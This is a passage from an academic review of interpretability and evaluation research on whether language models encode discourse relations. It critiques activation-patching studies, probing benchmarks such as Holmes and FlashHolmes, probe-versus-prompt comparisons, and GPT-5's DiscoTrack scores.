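Neither the connective nor the verb is enough to predict the answer here, because "so" leads to "able" in one row and "unable" in the other. Adding "not" to the first clause reverses the answers. With no examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. Neither model was fine-tuned, so their scores are better evidence than GPT-2's 80% that the models combine the connective with the first clause.

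To find where this happens, Bhattacharyya and Wein patched vectors between texts with "so" and "yet". They measured the change as

(D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

D is the score for one answer minus the score for the other. The base is the text that receives the vector, and the source is the text that supplies it. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model now answers as it would for the source.

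At the connective, patching the attention output changed Llama's answer only in early to middle layers. At the last token, just before the answer, patching a whole layer's output had little effect in the lower layers but reversed the answer from around layer 15 of 32 onward. Bhattacharyya and Wein concluded that early and middle layers work out the local meaning of the connective, and that later layers mostly pass on a decision already made.

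The same pattern would arise if the model merely copied the connective's identity to the last token. At first, the word "so" would be available only at its own position, and patching there would stop working once the information had spread to other tokens. From layer 15 on, the last token's vector might also contain just the answer "able", and patching it would then not show how the model reached that answer.

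The researchers also patched between sentences with and without "not", keeping the connective the same, and saw similar effects. This shows that the models use more than the connective. But patching still swaps a surface cue, the negation instead of the connective.

Their materials would allow a sharper test. In "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join the team" and "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam", the connectives differ but the answer is "able" in both. If the vector for "yet" encodes only the word itself, replacing the vector for "so" with it should change the answer in the second sentence to "unable". If it already encodes which outcome to expect, the answer should stay "able".

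Probes trained on individual attention heads predicted the answer almost perfectly from two heads in layer 3 at the connective, and from several heads in layers 13 and 14 at the last token. The training set had only 130 generated samples in a rigid format, so these probes could easily have relied on particular words.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also looked for the 1,000 most important connections in each circuit. Circuits found with and without worked examples in the prompt shared 51% of these connections for sentences with positive verbs such as "studied", but only 33.9% for negative verbs such as "breaks". With the same prompt format, circuits for positive and negative verbs shared 60.8% without examples and 79.4% with two. Prompt format evidently affects these circuits more than verb type does, which is another reason not to treat all of their connections as discourse knowledge.

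### How much order matters to prediction

Patching experiments can reveal what a model uses to choose between two prepared answers. They don't reveal how much discourse structure contributes to predicting ordinary text. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, approached that question by damaging the context. They trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Some models had 512 extra tokens of earlier text, others had a damaged version of it, and others had none. The share of the extra text's value that the damage destroys is

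A = (L_damaged − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where L is the average cost of predicting the next token. The table gives this share in per cent, for the 256 tokens immediately after the damaged text and for the 256 after those.

| Change to the earlier text | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16 | 35 |
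| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |
| Use even earlier text from the same document | 55 | 69 |

With all its words shuffled, the earlier text keeps 59% of its value for the nearer tokens and only 16% for the farther ones. Word order in distant text therefore matters, and the poor result for text from elsewhere in the document suggests that distant text contributes more than its topic. But sentence order matters little. Shuffling the sentences breaks most of the discourse relations between neighbouring sentences, and the text still keeps 83 to 86% of its value. With everything except nouns deleted, the text loses only 20% of its value for the nearer tokens.

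Discourse relations could still be useful to the models despite these figures. The text just before each predicted word was intact for all but the first few words after the damaged part, so the models could still use most links to the previous sentence. The averages also cover every token, and discourse may matter a great deal for the few that are connectives or pronouns. By current standards, the models were small and trained on little text.

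O'Connor and Andreas trained each model on the same kind of damaged text they tested it on. When they instead trained a model on normal text and damaged only the test data, deleting words did much more harm. A model can do badly on damaged input because the input is unfamiliar, even if the useful information is still there. The same applies to removing directions from BERT's vectors, since the later layers have never received vectors altered in this way. Removing random directions controls for this only in part, because it may disturb the vectors less.

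### Changing the relation while the cues stay the same

None of these experiments changes a discourse relation while holding the obvious surface cues constant. One way to do it would be to extend the earlier pair of sentences with "since" so that the first verb no longer predicts the relation:

| | "Since" gives a time | "Since" gives a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verb with "has" | Anna has slept badly since she moved house. | Anna has brought soup since she heard you were ill. |
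| Verb "is" | It is a year since Anna moved house. | It is quiet since Anna is asleep. |

A real test would need several hundred such texts, with length, negation and the second verb balanced in the same way. It would use a decoder with published weights that had not been fine-tuned on the task.

The researcher would average the vectors at the final full stop separately for texts where "since" marks a time and texts where it marks a reason, and use the difference between the averages as the direction for the relation. After each text, the model would continue the phrase "Here, 'since' means", and the researcher would compare the probabilities of "after" and "because". A decoder has not yet read this phrase when it processes the full stop, so the vector there can't simply contain the answer to it.

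The intervention would replace only the part of the vector along that direction with the same part of another text's vector. If the model uses the relation, its answer should change when the other text has a different relation but the same first verb, and stay the same when the other text has the same relation but a different first verb. If the direction reflects a surface cue instead, the results should depend on that cue. The researcher would repeat the exchange along random directions and along a direction for the first verb, making changes of equal size. Testing the direction on "as", which can also introduce a time or a reason, would show whether it works for more than one word.

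A positive result would be hard to explain by the connective or the verb. A negative result would be less clear, because the model might not interpret "since" until it reads the question. Tang and colleagues found a similar delay in CodeLlama, which gathered the contents of a box only once the question made clear which box mattered. To test for this, the researcher would also have to intervene at the tokens of the question, where it is harder to tell the relation from the answer.

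## Comparing discourse with grammar, and probes with prompts

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of probe on 59 models to compare how well the models encode discourse and grammar, and found that the probes did better on grammar.

Holmes was built because earlier probing results were hard to compare. Its paper reviewed 274 probing studies and found that only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. Holmes combines 208 English datasets, of which 19 concern word forms (morphology), 75 syntax, 67 meaning, 19 reasoning and 28 discourse. Half of the discourse datasets are about RST trees, such as how deep a span is in the tree, and eight are about relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank. The other six cover coreference, bridging, connectives and sentence order. None covers presupposition or implicature. Holmes does test whether a text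 presents an event as fact, which is close to speaker commitment, but it classifies this under meaning.

Waldis and colleagues froze each model, averaged the last-layer vectors of the relevant tokens, and trained a linear probe five times from different random starting points. They scored most tasks with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

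The five runs differed little, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. Selectivity averaged 0.31, although the researchers calculated it only for models with up to 200 million parameters. On average, sending the labels took 1.9 times as many bits without a probe as with one.

Scores were higher for word forms and syntax than for meaning, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that grammar is easier because it depends mostly on nearby words, while a rhetorical relation can link distant parts of a text. This explanation is plausible, but the scores can also differ for other reasons.

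### Scores without a common scale

Selectivity, the score minus the control score, does not make the tasks comparable, since it leaves surface cues in place and, for many discourse tasks, does little more than subtract chance performance. It would also tend to rise with the score whether or not the scores were reliable, so the correlation of 0.65 that Waldis and colleagues cite between the two is weak evidence of reliability.

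Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, published scores for each task in FlashHolmes, a version of Holmes with far fewer training examples. They tested multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, as well as DeBERTa and ELECTRA. The table gives their averages for each type of task. The last row is calculated from their scores for the seven discourse tasks with two labels.

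| Type of task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Syntax | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Meaning | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Discourse | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Discourse, two labels only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Every task about word forms has two labels, acceptable and unacceptable, but some discourse tasks have many. Among two-label tasks alone, the gap between word forms and discourse shrinks from 0.36 to 0.12 for BERT and from 0.55 to 0.31 for ELECTRA. The number of labels therefore explains much of the gap, but not all.

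Label frequencies matter as well. Suppose a task has K labels and the most common one applies to a share p of the test examples. A probe that always chooses that label gets

macro F1 = 2p / (K(1 + p))

With two labels and p = 3/4, this is 0.429, exactly what BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored on recognising the next sentence, so their probes probably gave the same answer every time. But Koto and colleagues' probe chose the right next sentence 99% of the time with an English BERT that read the context and the candidate together. The FlashHolmes score is therefore weak evidence that such models lack the information.

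A much lower score can be a better result. The four encoders scored between 0.06 and 0.08 on RST relations in FlashHolmes, which is far below 0.429 but may be well above what a constant answer would get. With 18 relations, the most common of which applies 37% of the time, as in Koto and colleagues' RST data, a constant answer would get only 0.03.

Grammar tasks have the same problem. Holmes counts sentence length as a syntax task, and all four encoders scored 0.048 on it, which is the score a probe would get by always choosing one of six equally common labels.

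The discourse scores hardly changed with the method of turning a sentence into one vector, so Nastase and Merlo thought the scores were probably close to the baseline. But for 10 of the 13 discourse tasks, the scores are identical to three decimal places under all three methods. Those tasks probably use only the vectors of marked spans, so the choice of method could not affect them.

A fairer comparison would measure how much of the possible improvement each probe achieves:

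(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Human accuracy could serve as the ceiling for probe scores. On DiscoEval's task of finding where a moved sentence belongs, chance is 20%, BERT scored 53.8%, and a person scored 84.7%, so BERT covered 52% of the distance from chance to the person's score. A recurrent network's vectors for the moved sentence alone give 43.2% accuracy, and from that baseline BERT covered only 26% of the distance. Comparing discourse with grammar would require surface baselines and human scores for both, and Holmes does not adjust its scores in this way.

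Another limitation, which Waldis and colleagues acknowledge, is that they probe only the last layer. In their appendix, they explain how they combined that layer's vectors but give no results for other layers. Probes often find both discourse and grammar more easily in the middle layers, so Holmes probably underestimates both. Without scores for each layer, we can't tell which it underestimates more.

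### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

Waldis and colleagues compared models by their winning rate, which is how often a model scores higher than the others on the same tasks. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders averaged 52% and six decoders averaged 21%. The difference was largest for word forms and syntax. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not match BERT at identifying the part of speech of very common words.

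Waldis and colleagues attribute the difference to decoders not seeing later context, but the choice of layer may also contribute. A decoder's last layer is used to predict the next token, which may no longer require the current token's part of speech. So the result does not show that a large decoder as a whole encodes less grammatical information than BERT.

Larger models had higher winning rates. In two families with several model sizes, the rates ranged from about 20 to 60% for Pythia, a family of decoders, and from 40 to 70% for T5. Winning rates for word forms and syntax jumped once Pythia passed 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passed 1 billion, then rose slowly. The rates for discourse started higher and rose more steadily.

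However, a winning rate only ranks models, so a tiny difference counts as a full win. On RST relations, Nastase and Merlo's four encoders scored between 0.059 and 0.076, a spread no larger than the typical variation between runs of the same probe in Holmes. Averaging over many tasks removes some of this noise, but a steady rise in the winning rate does not show how much more discourse information the larger models contain.

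Newer models seem at first to give a clearer answer. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, ran FlashHolmes on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models while studying how well such models predict brain activity. They write that discourse scores, including those for bridging and coreference, increase substantially with size. Their tables show something else:

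| Task | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.411 | 0.352 | 0.794 | 0.392 | 0.417 | 0.776 |
| Bridging, pairs of phrases | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.683 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.703 |
| Bridging, whole sentences | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

Coreference scores rise sharply in the largest models while bridging scores fall, but a change of metric could explain both. If two thirds of the examples have the same label, a probe that always chooses that label has an accuracy of 0.667, an F1 of 0.800 for that label and a macro F1 of 0.400. On sentence-level bridging, the larger models' scores match the 0.667 accuracy, the smaller models' scores match the 0.800 F1, and all four of Nastase and Merlo's encoders scored 0.400.

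The jump in coreference from about 0.4 to 0.78 or 0.79 could also come from reporting accuracy in place of macro F1. In the coreference data that Li, Cotterell and Sachan used, always giving the more common answer would score 0.78 in accuracy and 0.44 in macro F1. This is only an inference from the numbers, but until someone checks it, these tables are poor evidence that size improves discourse knowledge.

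Waldis and colleagues report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average winning rate by 10% for word forms, 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning, but lowered it by 3% for meaning and 1% for discourse. They conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it.

The discourse figure doesn't support this. It averages very different results, from −13% for Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters to +13% for Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion. The 11 changes in their table actually average +0.4%, and six are increases. Reasoning improved almost as much as syntax, which also fits the conclusion badly. On this evidence, instruction tuning has no consistent effect on how well a linear probe can predict discourse labels from the last layer.

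### When a probe and a prompt disagree

Waldis and colleagues describe Holmes as a test of competence. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky used this word for a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, and called the use of the language performance. A model's competence is what its internal states contain, and its performance is the answers it gives. A probe measures competence imperfectly, since surface cues can raise its score.

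Researchers can test a model without a probe by measuring the probabilities it gives to text or by prompting it. Hu and Levy (2023) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to words or sentences with its answers to three kinds of prompt about them. The prompts differed in how far the words or sentences in question were from the point where the model had to answer.

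He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, added probes to this comparison. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentence pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". They checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, prompted it to choose the better English sentence, and trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to recognise acceptable sentences. The probes did best and the prompts worst. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompts 56.1%, which is not far above chance.

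The researchers treat the probe's score as a reliable measure of competence. But the probe learned from thousands of labelled sentences, while the prompt included no examples, so part of the 41-point gap may come from that training. The researchers did lower the probe's score if a probe could also succeed with a random vector for each sentence. However, a random vector contains no information about an unseen sentence, so this can correct for repeated sentences but not for surface cues.

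Instruction tuning did not significantly change the probes' scores, but it significantly improved the answers to prompts about grammar. This suggests that tuning mainly helped the models use or express what they already encoded. The study did not test discourse, so it is unclear whether the same holds there.

Waldis and colleagues compared how probes and prompts rank 40 decoders on 22 grammar tasks. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05, but most of the prompt scores were below chance, so the ranking by prompts was probably mostly noise. The ranking of models on Holmes's discourse tasks correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.58) with OpenLLM, a benchmark of general prompted tasks such as mathematics. This could be because larger models do better at both.

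On discourse, probes sometimes succeed where prompts fail, and sometimes the reverse happens. De Langis and colleagues' probes could tell coherent stories from incoherent ones, but most of the models gave the two versions similar ratings when prompted. The models may not have used the information, or they may have been unable to turn it into a rating on a seven-point scale.

A model can also answer correctly when a probe fails. Tang and colleagues' probes usually failed to predict which box held an object, although CodeLlama could output the contents of a given box. By writing out its reasoning, a model can even derive information that was in none of its vectors for the original passage. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't answer correctly.

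### Testing discourse by prompting

Some of the best models can only be tested through their answers. Bu and colleagues designed DiscoTrack to test models this way. Its 11 tasks cover entities, bridging, discourse relations and salience (how important an entity is in a text). Six of the tasks are multilingual, covering 12 languages in all, and the other five are in English only.

An entity's salience was measured by how many of five summaries of the document mentioned it. For coreference, the wrong pairs were deliberately confusing: each used the incorrect antecedent that an automatic system ranked as most likely. Matching gender or number is less helpful with such pairs, because the system would probably have rejected candidates that did not match.

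The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in per cent, averaged over languages where there are several.

| Task | No examples in the prompt | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name the three most salient entities | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Decide whether one entity is more salient than another | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| Name the entity mentioned most often | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| Count an entity's mentions | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Decide whether two phrases corefer | 60.7 | 73.2 |
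| Choose one of 17 discourse relations | 48.0 | 38.4 |
| Mark the connectives in a sentence | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| Supply an implicit connective | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| Detect a bridging phrase | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Choose one of 11 types of bridging | 21.9 | 31.5 |
| Find a bridging phrase's antecedent | 38.5 | 39.0 |

GPT-5 had the highest overall average, 44.3% with examples, followed by GPT-4o mini at 42.2%. The best of the three smaller models, Aya Expanse with 8 billion parameters, averaged 27%. The two human annotators did better than every model on English samples of all 11 tasks, though they also made mistakes.

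Many of these tasks require more than discourse knowledge. To count mentions, a model has to link pronouns to names, but also count accurately and follow the annotators' rules about what a mention is. The correct counts are spread evenly from 1 to 20, so always giving the same number would be right about 5% of the time. GPT-5 was right 8% of the time, so it cannot do the whole task reliably from a simple prompt, but we can't tell from this score which part it gets wrong.

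The coreference scores also need a baseline. With examples in the prompt, Aya scored exactly 50% in English, Czech, Polish and Russian, which is what it would score by always giving the same answer to balanced questions. In French it scored 93.8%, with or without examples, which suggests that about 94% of the French questions have the same answer. GPT-5 scored only 19.6% in French without examples and 75.8% with them. A few examples are very unlikely to have taught it French coreference, so the lower score must mostly reflect how it interpreted the question.

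The relation task allows a rough comparison with probes, because its data comes largely from DISRPT, which Eichin and colleagues also used. Their probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was about as accurate (49.1%) as GPT-5 without examples. The probe had learned the annotators' labels from a large training set, while GPT-5 was given only a one-sentence definition of each, so the similar scores don't show that the small Llama model knows as much about discourse relations as GPT-5. The test examples and label definitions also differ somewhat.

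Bu and colleagues used simple prompts and did not ask the models to reason step by step, so GPT-5 might have done better with other instructions. Its scores also don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.
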